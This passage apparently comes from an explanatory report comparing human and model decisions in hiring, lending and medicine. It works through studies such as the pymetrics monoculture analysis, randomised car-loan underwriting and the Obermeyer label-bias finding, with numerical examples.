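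Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12 percent more likely to get an offer. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* adds that they were 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to still be in it after 30 days. If the recruiters had merely become more lenient, the additional hires would probably have left sooner than the others, but these figures don't show that. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI's interviews to be worse than their own.

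The likely explanation is that recruiters had better information, because applicants gave the AI more relevant answers and fewer vague ones. The experiment therefore supports replacing the interviewer, but it does not show whether a model would choose better than a recruiter with the same transcript. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7 percent of the AI's interviews and that recruiters needed about twice as long to review its notes. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, cautions that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one family of jobs.

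The evidence on language models that screen résumés is much thinner. The same review includes ConFit v2, a 2025 system that uses a language model to help match résumés to jobs. On two real datasets, its recall, the share of known matches it finds, was on average 13.8 percentage points higher than its predecessor's. Another 2025 test gave AI agents 50 real headhunting tasks, such as mapping companies and finding candidates. Both tests measure search. If a "known match" is someone a recruiter once approved, high recall means the system reproduces past selections well, which is the same problem as using "hired" as a label.

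A language model can read the whole résumé, so a recruiter should have less information that the model lacks. How much that helps will depend on the employer. At the company Li and colleagues studied, making the standard model's existing variables more detailed did not improve its AUC.

### One vendor, 156 employers

The comparisons so far cover one employer's choice between a person and a model, or pool many employers that choose separately. Employers that buy their models from the same vendor may no longer be making separate decisions. A *monoculture* is a market in which many institutions decide with the same model or closely similar ones. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained one vendor's records, those of pymetrics, from December 2018 to December 2022. They cover 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions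 at 156 employers.

Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model therefore learns to predict whether an applicant resembles the people who already work there. It recommends applicants who score above 0.5, who account for about 58 percent of applications. Employers rarely consider the rest any further.

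As a rule of thumb, American regulators may investigate *adverse impact* when a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the rate of the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Pymetrics passed this test over all positions together, since its models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 percent of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3 percent. Black applicants sent about a quarter of their applications to positions with adverse impact against them.

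Pooling can hide differences that run in opposite directions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but seldom for finance jobs. Suppose it recommends 80 percent of Black applicants and 60 percent of white applicants for warehouse jobs, and 40 and 60 percent for finance jobs. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two, the pooled rate is 60 percent for both groups, but the Black rate in finance is 0.67 times the white rate. The higher warehouse rate doesn't help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* lists a similar finding from an audit of about 497,000 records from a public employment service, where overall parity hid gaps by salary and age.

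The games do not ask about race, and pymetrics tries to remove such gaps from each model before using it. The remaining gaps do not prove illegal discrimination, because the researchers could not test whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. They also had no measure of how well the models predict job performance. Most applicants had not stated their race, so the true number of affected positions may well be higher.

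### Rejected by every employer

Bommasani and colleagues also followed individuals across applications. They found that 10 percent of people who applied to four positions, and 4 percent of those who applied to ten, were recommended for none of them. The second figure represents only about 21 people, because 522 applied to exactly ten positions. But more than half a million people applied to at least two, and at every number of applications, unanimous rejection was more common than it would be if the decisions were independent.

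On average, the models reject about 42 percent of applications. If each decision were independent, the chance of four rejections in a row would be 0.42⁴, or about 3 percent, and the chance of ten would be about 0.02 percent. Some positions are harder to get than others, so the researchers calculated their baseline from each position's own rejection rate. The observed rates of repeated rejection were still well above that baseline.

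To see how decisions become linked, let r be one applicant's own chance of rejection at a typical position. Then

share rejected by all k positions = average of rᵏ

If r is the same for everyone, this is the independent rate. If r varies, it is higher. Suppose every position rejects 40 percent of applicants, but one applicant in five has an r of 0.8 and the rest have an r of 0.3. Then 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ of applicants, or about 2.1 percent, would be rejected by all ten positions they applied to. With an r of 0.4 for everyone, the figure would be 0.01 percent. If all ten positions used an identical model, it would be 40 percent, because anyone rejected by one would be rejected by all.

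Identical models were rare at pymetrics. Employers shared 42 of them, and very few people applied to two employers with the same one. Reused data linked employers' decisions more than shared models did. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics stored an applicant's results and used them again for any application in the next 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a headache could carry that result into every application for eleven months. With independent interviewers, the effect of a bad day is noise that a second interview may cancel, but reusing the results makes it an error shared by all the employers.

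Yet r would also vary if some applicants were less suitable, and then even independent recruiters would often reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they compared pymetrics with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms without a common vendor. Unanimous rejections in that experiment were about as common as independent decisions would produce. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experiment used résumés designed to be about equally appealing, so r could hardly vary much whatever method the firms used. Real applicants differ more, and some of the excess unanimous rejections at pymetrics probably reflect those differences.

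The researchers had pymetrics score a sample of applicants with 495 models, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of the models. But people do not apply to 495 jobs. In a more realistic simulation, in which applicants chose among positions that drew similar people, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. Buying from different vendors may not make the decisions independent, since Bommasani and colleagues warn that models built on the same training data or base model can also reject the same people.

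### Is monoculture itself the problem?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that most complaints about monoculture fail. Their main point is that sharing a model doesn't change how many applicants are left without a job, unless it somehow causes firms to leave vacancies unfilled. Suppose two firms have one job each, and three people apply to both. If the firms share a model that ranks the applicants A, B, C, the first firm hires A, the second hires B, and C has no job. If the firms use different models, someone other than C may be left out, but one person still has no job.

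They also argue that whether a shared model makes the exclusion of a whole group more likely depends on how biased the available models are. Suppose 100 applicants compete for 90 jobs, each at a different firm. A shared model excludes a group completely if it ranks all its members in the bottom ten. Ninety different models are far less likely to all rank the group there, but they can still exclude it, because a person can miss out even when every firm's model ranks them second, if each firm's first choice is someone different. Using different models helps if every available model is extremely biased against some group, but a shared model is safer if none is.

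The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the pymetrics study, has argued elsewhere that applicants need a real chance of being considered by a person. She argues that those whom a shared model screens out everywhere could reasonably object to a system that denies them this chance when cheap alternatives exist. For example, firms could randomise some of their screening decisions. Hedden and Raghavan reply that getting past the first screen is of little use to someone who does not then get the job.

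That reply is persuasive about a single round of hiring. Over several rounds, it matters whether the same people keep being rejected, since long unemployment does more damage than a short spell and can deter later employers. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent model would respond to new qualifications and recent work, so the ranking would change. But the pymetrics models scored stored game results, which a new qualification could not alter and an applicant could not replace for 330 days. The objection seems to hold against this kind of monoculture, though a vendor could meet much of it by letting people play again.

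Hedden and Raghavan take the argument from lost information more seriously. Several imperfect models with independent errors together provide more information than one model of the same quality, just as Goldberg's psychologists did better as a group. In their simulations with 1,000 applicants, firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared one estimate. They also cite a proof by Raghavan and the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg that two firms can each gain by switching to a more accurate shared model and still make worse hires overall. But the best results in the simulations came from a different kind of monoculture, in which all firms shared the average of their separate estimates. Real recruiters and models also tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the advantage of variety.

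The objection they find most compelling is that a monoculture may explore too little. If theatre graduates do badly in their first few interviews by chance, a single model that always selects the candidates with the highest current estimates may never select them again. With many separate models, some will have data from theatre graduates who had better luck and will keep selecting them. Even with a shared model, firms must explore somewhat because they can't all hire the same person. In the simulations, separate models still led to more discovery than one shared model of the same quality.

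A shared model could include an uncertainty bonus like the one Li and colleagues tested, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that users would always want it. The firm that interviews the theatre graduate pays for the interview, while all the vendor's other clients benefit from what it learns. Pooling everyone's estimates also has a practical difficulty. If part of the useful variety comes from individual hiring managers, the vendor would have to keep asking all of them for their opinions, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

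## Lending: automated underwriting and applicants with little credit history

*Underwriting* is deciding whether to lend to an applicant and on what terms. A lender has a better label for training a model than an employer whose records show only whom it hired, because the lender's accounts show within months or years whether each borrower repaid or defaulted.

An underwriting model first estimates the chance of default, p, from facts such as the applicant's credit score, income, debts and past bankruptcies. It then turns that chance into a price. Suppose a lender pays 5 percent for its own funds, makes one-year loans and recovers 60 percent of the principal when a borrower defaults. It breaks even when

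(1 − p) × (1 + interest rate) + 0.6p = 1.05

An applicant with a 10 percent chance of default has to pay 10 percent interest, and one with a 20 percent chance has to pay about 16 percent. Finally, the lender sets a cut-off. If it can't charge more than 20 percent interest, it loses money on anyone whose chance of default is above 25 percent and should refuse them.

A loan officer may have discretion over any of these steps. In the three main studies, car-loan underwriters chose interest rates from a guideline, examiners at a short-term lender could only approve or refuse, and suppliers selling on credit could raise or lower a recommended limit.

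### A randomised test on car loans

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) provides the most direct test of replacing human underwriters with a model. A large American lender that buys car loans from more than 4,000 dealerships introduced automated underwriting in 2013 while keeping its human underwriters. About 2 million applications went at random to one or the other, and about 140,000 became loans.

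Loans underwritten by people earned a profit of 26.4 percent of the amount invested, and loans underwritten by the model earned 2.7 percentage points more. The model's loans were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a relative reduction of 6.8 percent. About 40 percent of the loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers estimated their eventual profit. But the profit gap was still 2.5 points among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term fell within the study.

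The trial changed more than who made the prediction. Human underwriters followed a guideline that sorted applicants into risk tiers and gave everyone in a tier the same rate. Jansen and colleagues explain that the model put the same kinds of facts into a regression equation. Some of its advantage may therefore come from abandoning the tiers, which the lender could have done without replacing anyone. Interest rates on the model's loans were also 0.44 points higher, so borrowers paid for part of the extra profit. Because lenders bid against each other for these loans, the underwriters and the model may have ended up with different borrowers. The profit gap was still 2.4 points after adjusting for the recorded features of the borrower, the loan and the car.

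The lender restricted loans to risky borrowers above 125 percent of the car's value, and human underwriters did especially badly near that limit. Just below it, an underwriter could offer a risky borrower a competitive rate and win the loan. Human underwriters' loans there went to riskier borrowers at lower rates than the model's loans, and after three years their default rate was about 8 percentage points higher. Jansen and colleagues attribute this to a conflict of interest, since underwriters who want to win loans gain from bending the rule while the lender bears the losses.

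The researchers also rated how hard each loan's outcome was to predict. Underwriters and the model did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but underwriters did worse on complex and risky ones. This is evidence against the common hope that an experienced officer can make up for a thin credit file. However, these underwriters reviewed applications sent in by dealers, so they may have had little private information to add.

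### Examiners paid for the wrong outcome

In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) studied 45,507 first-time applicants to a British lender whose loans averaged about £290 at an annual rate of about 660 percent. Each branch assigned applicants to examiners by blind rotation, matching immigrants with examiners of the same background. Examiners met each applicant once and decided on the spot. Applicants assigned to the most lenient of the 254 examiners were 36 percentage points more likely to take out a loan than those assigned to the strictest.

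An examiner's bonus rose with the number of loans and fell with defaults in the first few months. But the lender's profit depended mainly on customers who kept topping up their loans over the next year or two. A borrower with an unsteady income might miss an early payment and still be profitable.

The researchers compared *marginal* applicants, whom a lenient examiner would approve and a strict one would refuse. Marginal immigrants earned the lender £570 more than marginal native-born applicants, and marginal older applicants earned it £347 more than marginal younger ones. If examiners had been maximising long-run profit, these differences should have been close to zero. Early default rates did not differ significantly, which suggests that examiners held everyone to the standard that determined their bonus. But this evidence is imprecise. Marginal older applicants defaulted an estimated 14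 percentage points less often than marginal younger ones, a difference that could still be due to chance.

Dobbie's team then used contraction, the method from the New York bail study, to compare the examiners with models. The second most lenient fifth of examiners refused a share of applicants 8.5 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth did. The table compares the results of those extra refusals with the results if a model trained on each column's outcome had chosen which extra applicants to refuse.

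| Who chooses the extra refusals | Change in profit per applicant | Change in default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | −£29 | −2.3 points |
| Model with all recorded facts | +£38 | −4.8 points |
| Model without nationality, age or gender | +£33 | −3.9 points |

Dobbie and colleagues conclude that examiners were nearly as good as the model at avoiding early default. That seems generous for this group, since the model cut defaults by twice as much as the examiners did. But the examiners' extra refusals lost the lender money, and refusing applicants at random would have been more profitable. The researchers estimate that letting the profit model make every decision would raise profit per applicant by more than 21 percent.

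A model trained on early default would have repeated much of the examiners' mistake. Immigrants and older applicants were more likely to default early than other applicants who would bring in the same long-run profit, so using early default as a proxy for that profit counted against them. Much of the gain therefore depended on choosing a better label. The lender could in principle have changed the examiners' bonus instead, but 62 percent of examiners left within six months, too soon to measure their long-run results. A gain for this lender also doesn't imply a gain for its customers, because the most profitable borrowers are often those who keep renewing a very expensive loan.

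### Letting lenders adjust the model

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested the effect of adding human discretion, whereas the car-loan trial removed it. The 428 lenders in the study were companies that let business customers pay for goods later. All subscribed to a service whose neural network predicted whether a customer would pay on time and recommended a credit limit. In December 2018, a random half received a slider for raising or lowering the limit to reflect their own expertise and private information.

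The companies with the slider shifted credit between customers without lending more overall. Over the next two months, their payment defaults fell by 13 percent more than those of the other companies. The improvement came almost entirely from private businesses without social media accounts, which the model had little data on. For publicly traded companies and for private ones with social media accounts, the slider made no detectable difference. It worsened payment performance among customers that many suppliers were competing for. But companies with the slider also had a much larger increase in orders, so some may have knowingly accepted late payment to win sales, a trade-off the model could not account for.

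The trial compares more discretion with less, so it doesn't show how the model would have done alone. Many companies without the slider could also depart from the recommendations, and actual lending differed from the recommended limit by 62 percent on average. Costello and colleagues chose their subgroups without registering a plan in advance, although earlier theory suggested most of them. Their published 2020 version again reports lower credit risk and higher orders for the companies with the slider.

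The two trials had different results on hard cases, with people doing worst on complex car loans but improving on the model for obscure businesses. The likeliest explanation is that the suppliers knew more about their applicants. They dealt with the same customers repeatedly, and some kept notes on them. One customer, for example, had assured its supplier that it would eventually pay because the supplier had given it 45 days' credit from the start. Car-loan underwriters seldom have this kind of information.

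Evidence from China supports that explanation. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a small-business lender in Zhejiang. According to the slides *The value of Man in AI and Man*, the lender's loan officers decided alone until 2020, then an AI model decided alone, and since mid-2023 officers have decided with the model's recommendations. The officers added more to profit when decisions used more "soft" information and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. How officers treat the advice may also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations.

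A language model could also read a supplier's notes, which would turn some of this private information into recorded facts. The car-loan, short-term-loan and supplier studies all used older kinds of models, so we can't tell from them how much of the officers' advantage would remain.

### Two equally reliable groups

A model can be right on average about every group and still serve one of them badly. Suppose two groups each have 50 safe applicants, with a 2 percent chance of default, and 50 risky ones, with an 18 percent chance. Group A has long credit histories, so the model correctly sorts 90 percent of its applicants into safe and risky. Group B has *thin files*, with few past loans, so the model sorts only 60 percent correctly.

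| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Default risk of those the model sorts as safe | 3.6% | 8.4% |
| Default risk of those the model sorts as risky | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| Approved with a cut-off of 6% | 50 | 0 |
| Safe applicants refused with a cut-off of 6% | 5 | 50 |
| Approved with a cut-off of 12% | 50 | 100 |

If the model predicts exactly these risks, it is calibrated for both groups, and its average prediction is 10 percent for each. But with a cut-off of 6 percent, nobody in Group B gets a loan. In the error formula, V is about 23 for Group A and 61 for Group B. Poor data pull each prediction towards the group's average, which hurts safe applicants when the lender is strict. When the lender is lenient, poor data help risky applicants, as in the last row.

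Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used credit records for 50 million people and found that the accuracy of a widely used American credit score differed between groups. Among mortgage applicants, the score's AUC was 7 percent lower for ethnic minorities than for other applicants, and 9 percent lower for the poorest quarter than for the rest. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts.

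Blattner and Nelson tried more sophisticated modelling, training a separate model for each group and also giving the groups equal weight in training, but neither step noticeably narrowed the gap in accuracy. Adding payday-loan records did not reduce it either. The same facts seem to predict default in much the same way in every group, but disadvantaged applicants have less informative files. Differences in the files' length, variety and record of past defaults accounted for about half of the gap. Some of the rest may reflect less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder for any model to predict.

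To estimate how many loans this prevents, the researchers built a model of the mortgage market. If minority applicants' scores were as precise as other people's, their approval rate would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. For low-income applicants the gain would be only 0.8 points, partly because better data would also expose more bad risks. In another simulation, lenders used the credit score alone, and wrongful refusals rose most among disadvantaged applicants. That simulation removed ordinary figures such as deposit size along with the loan officer's impressions, so the result is only weak evidence for keeping the officer.

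Better prediction technology can also benefit some groups more than others. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compares a traditional regression with machine learning for predicting default on American mortgages. Machine learning lowered the predicted risk for about 65 percent of white and Asian borrowers but about 50 percent of Black and Hispanic borrowers, according to their VoxEU column. Fuster and colleagues expect it to increase approvals in every group, but average interest rates could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. A higher predicted risk may correct an underestimate by the older method. These effects are simulated for borrowers who already had mortgages.

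Lending models can also make errors in a disadvantaged group's favour. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lending platform and found that loans to men and to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to others. They trace the difference to poor calibration, which gave these borrowers relatively cheap loans. This is bias in the sense of an error in one direction, and a lender can detect it by comparing predicted with actual defaults in each group. A lender who ran the same check on the model in the table above would find nothing wrong.

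### Guessing how refused applicants would have paid

Lenders can compare predicted with actual defaults only for people who received loans, which is a case of the selective-labels problem. The credit industry uses the term *reject inference* for estimating how refused applicants would have paid. According to Blattner and Nelson, lenders often leave these applicants out. Others impute the missing outcomes with a model trained on approved applicants. In a variant called *parcelling*, an analyst first increases the predicted default rates, on the grounds that refused applicants are probably riskier than they appear on paper.

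Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of them default. Its model predicts that 12 percent of the 300 refused applicants, or 36, would have defaulted. An analyst who thinks the true rate is twice as high enters 72 instead. The estimated default rate for all 1,000 applicants is then either 7.1 or 10.7 percent, and the lender can't tell from its records which is closer. A new model trained on data that includes the analyst's estimate will be fitted to the assumed defaults in the same way as the observed ones.

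Credit bureau records can show how some refused applicants repaid other debts, because a person refused by one lender may borrow from another. Blattner and Nelson checked whether refused mortgage applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. Counting a single missed card payment as a default would have identified more of the people who would default on a mortgage, but also many who would not. More than 90 percent of the applicants had at least one other loan on file, but the method is much less useful for people with no credit history, whose missing outcomes are the hardest to guess.

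Blattner and Nelson also used regulators' examinations of how well banks serve their local communities. Banks lend more just before an examination, so they approve some applicants they would normally refuse. Dividing the extra defaults by the extra loans, as in the comparison of strict and lenient bail judges, gives the default rate of these marginal borrowers. It was 6.9 percent for minority borrowers and 6.3 percent for others. Banks therefore seem to have held both groups to about the same standard, even though noisier scores made it harder for minority applicants to show they met it.

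Examinations reveal little about applicants far below the cut-off, so a lender has to lend to some of them to learn more. By the break-even formula above, 100 one-year loans of $5,000 at 10 percent interest would lose about $35,000 if the analyst's estimate of a 24 percent default rate is right, and about $5,000 if the model's estimate of 12 percent is right.

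## Medicine: what the model is trained to predict

Hospitals rarely have a label as good as a lender's repayment records. They want to know who is ill, who needs care and who would benefit from it, but their records contain bills, test results and the diagnoses that doctors chose to enter. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y* for the outcome people care about and Y for the label that stands in for it. A model that predicts Y almost perfectly can still be badly wrong about Y*.

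The gap also makes it harder to compare people with models. Guerdan and colleagues point out that a doctor usually tries to judge Y*, but researchers tend to score both the doctor and the model on Y. A doctor who recognises an illness that never enters the records then counts as mistaken. Treatment can widen the gap. A care programme may improve a patient's health but raise the cost of their care, which makes the patient look sicker if cost is the label.

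### Spending in place of illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial models to choose patients. By industry estimates, such models score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses one model's scores and inputs, and later health records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put patients forward for enrolment if their scores were in the top 3 percent. It referred everyone else above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

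The model did not use race. It was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and anaemia.

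The label caused the difference. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, including transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care, but one gets only $8,200. A model that predicted spending perfectly would score them at $10,000 and $8,200, and a programme with a cut-off of $9,000 would admit only the first. An audit that compared predicted with actual spending would not detect this error, which makes it entrenched.

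### Changing the label

To measure the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients with the same method, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
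| Spending on emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the highest-scoring group nearly doubles from the first row to the last, yet a developer could defend any of these models because each predicts all three outcomes reasonably well.

The model's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the label with an index that combined health and spending, without changing the inputs or the training method. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

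Doctors had corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who entered the hospital's programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 percent. Administrative rules also affected who enrolled, so these figures are only a rough measure of the doctors' judgement, but they are a reason not to rely on overrides to correct for a bad label.

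A count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, because a condition enters the count only after a doctor diagnoses it. Patients with poor access to care may therefore look healthier than they are. The programme is meant for the patients who would benefit most, and health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs.

### When more facts make a model worse

Giving a model more relevant facts reduces V in the error formula, and therefore the model's error, if the label is the outcome itself or differs from it only by independent noise. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that extra facts can fail to reduce error when the label is biased. Its main example is arrest, the usual label for crime. Arrest is a biased label because the same behaviour leads to more arrests where there are more police.

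Suppose two equally large groups of defendants have the same ages and the same number of past arrests, but one group lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. It takes fewer offences to build up that many arrests there, so this group is less likely to offend again.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of offending again | 30% | 40% |
| Chance that an offence leads to arrest | 50% | 20% |
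| Predicted chance of arrest, model with neighbourhood | 15% | 8% |
| Predicted chance of arrest, model without neighbourhood | 11.5% | 11.5% |

Knowing the neighbourhood helps the model predict arrests but makes it rank the two groups the wrong way round for crime. Its mean squared error as an estimate of offending is about 625, compared with 577 for the simpler model. Both errors are large because most offences lead to no arrest. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that the difference follows a formula:

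added error = A − 2C

A is how much the extra fact reduces squared error in predicting the label. C is the average covariance between the fuller model's prediction and the true outcome among people who have the same other recorded facts. Here A is 12.25 and C is −17.5, so the added error is 47.25. If the two chances of offending were swapped, A would be 49 and C would be 35, and including the neighbourhood would reduce error by 21.

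Anyone with arrest records can calculate A, but C depends on crimes that nobody recorded. The researchers trained models on 25,918 real felony cases from one American county, using later arrests as the label, but had to simulate how often people actually offended. Leaving out location improved predictions of crime when the researchers assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas offend less than others with the same age and record, and worsened them when they assumed those people offend considerably more. The study can't establish which assumption is true, so a court that wants to add location to a score has to argue for one of them.

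Health data allow a more direct check, because later illness is on record. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used synthetic data that the spending study's researchers had released in place of the real records to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict spending, one on 150 facts, including past spending and demographics, and the other on only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients. Including past spending did harm here because it is a good guide to future spending, which the models were trained to predict.

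### Heart-attack tests for the wrong patients

Researchers can use a model with an imperfect label to find doctors' mistakes if they check its predictions against other outcomes. Emergency doctors who suspect a blocked heart artery can order further tests, some of them invasive. In the slides *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer (2023) estimates that up to 90 percent of these tests are wasted, although missed heart attacks are still the top malpractice claim. He also asks whether a model of heart attacks should predict troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, or a particular pattern on an electrocardiogram. The two do not always identify the same patients.

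Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used data on emergency patients whom doctors had tested to train a model to predict whether the test would lead to a procedure to open or bypass a blocked artery. They found that doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and who gained nothing from the test. Doctors also sent home many patients whose risk was predictably high, some of whom soon had heart attacks or died.

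Neither caution nor money easily explains both errors. A hospital that profits from tests might order too many, but it would have no reason to skip the riskiest patients. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are high-risk and a doctor orders 100 tests, of which 60 go to low-risk patients. Then 60 high-risk patients go home untested, and a rule that only cut the number of tests would not help them. According to Mullainathan and Obermeyer, doctors make these mistakes partly because they use too simple a picture of risk and partly because they give too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain.

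Over-testing is easy to confirm because the low-risk patients who were tested have results. Under-testing is harder to confirm because untested patients have none, a problem known as selective labels. One of the two ways the researchers dealt with this was to follow untested patients for later heart attacks, cardiac arrests and deaths, since a blocked artery can cause harm even if no doctor has looked for it. These outcomes don't always show that a patient should have been tested, because some deaths have other causes and some patients may have been too frail to benefit from a test.

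They also compared shifts, because some emergency teams test more readily than others and patients don't choose which team is working when they arrive. High-risk patients who came in during high-testing shifts were less likely to die, while extra testing made no detectable difference to low-risk patients. This comparison doesn't require guessing what an untested patient's result would have been, but it assumes that teams that test more don't also give better care in other ways. The study supports using a model to move tests from low-risk to high-risk patients, although no hospital let the model decide.

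### Skill and caution among radiologists

Doctors also differ from one another, and a model that replaced them would remove those differences. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied chest X-rays from American veterans' hospitals, where chance largely determines which radiologist reads which image. Some radiologists diagnosed pneumonia much more often than others. On average, those radiologists also missed more cases, whereas they would have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in caution. The researchers counted a miss when a patient left without a diagnosis and turned out soon afterwards to have pneumonia.

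The invented figures below show why caution cannot explain this pattern. Each radiologist reads 1,000 comparable X-rays, 100 of which show pneumonia.

| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses of pneumonia | 110 | 140 |
| Correct diagnoses | 90 | 75 |
| False positives | 20 | 65 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 25 |

A more cautious version of A would miss fewer than 10 cases. B misses 25 because B is worse at reading X-rays. B may still be right to diagnose often, since missing pneumonia is usually worse than treating a healthy patient, and a radiologist who can't tell sick patients from healthy ones should lean towards treatment. Chan and colleagues estimate that differences in skill account for 39 percent of the variation in radiologists' decisions. A guideline that made everyone diagnose the same share of patients would therefore do less good than better training, and it would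 make B miss even more cases.

Their result is also a reason for caution about the methods researchers use to study bail judges. For A and B, the instrumental-variable formula gives (75 − 90)/(140 − 110), or a risk of minus 50 percent, which is impossible. Monotonicity fails here because B misses some patients whom A diagnoses.

### Radiologists who see a model's predictions

When skill varies this much, a model can outperform most radiologists without outperforming the best. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They randomized whether a radiologist saw the patient's clinical history and whether the radiologist saw predictions from a model trained on about 250,000 X-rays. The model used only the image, and its AUC of 0.85 was higher than that of 78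 percent of the radiologists.

Seeing the model's predictions nevertheless didn't improve the radiologists' average performance, although it moved their estimates about 18 percent closer to those predictions. The predictions helped when the model was confident that a disease was absent and hurt when it was uncertain. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0 percent, so they had useful information that the model lacked. The best possible combination of a radiologist's estimate and the model's would have had an AUC of 0.88.

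Agarwal and colleagues trace the missing gain to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the model's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose 20 percent of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance at 50 percent. The model also gives 50 percent, based only on the same shadow. The prediction adds no information, so the radiologist should stay at 50 percent, but counting it as separate evidence would raise the estimate to 80 percent.

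Double counting can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. If the model gives 30 percent, the same radiologist would raise their estimate to 63 percent, because 30 is still above the average of 20. But if both estimates come from the same shadow, the model's lower figure is more likely a reason for the radiologist to lower theirs. More information therefore does not guarantee a better decision, even when the information is good.

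The researchers conclude that most cases should go either to the model alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the model's prediction. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, and the cardiologist Eric Topol made a similar argument for a clear separation of roles in an editorial. The argument would be weaker if training taught radiologists to combine the model's prediction with their own judgment correctly, because using both would then be best for many more patients.

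All these results depend on a label that is a human judgement. "Accuracy" in the experiment means agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. For example, only imaging, surgery or an autopsy can confirm an enlarged heart. Averaging the opinions does not remove a misconception that all five radiologists share. The comparison also put the model at some disadvantage, because the experts saw the clinical history, which the model did not have. The main findings held under several other ways of constructing the label.

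Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* notes that training sets also often include only images with an unambiguous diagnosis, so models tend to perform best on the cases doctors already find easiest. In one 2022 study, a model for detecting pneumonia did badly when the disease was mild or resembled other lung conditions.

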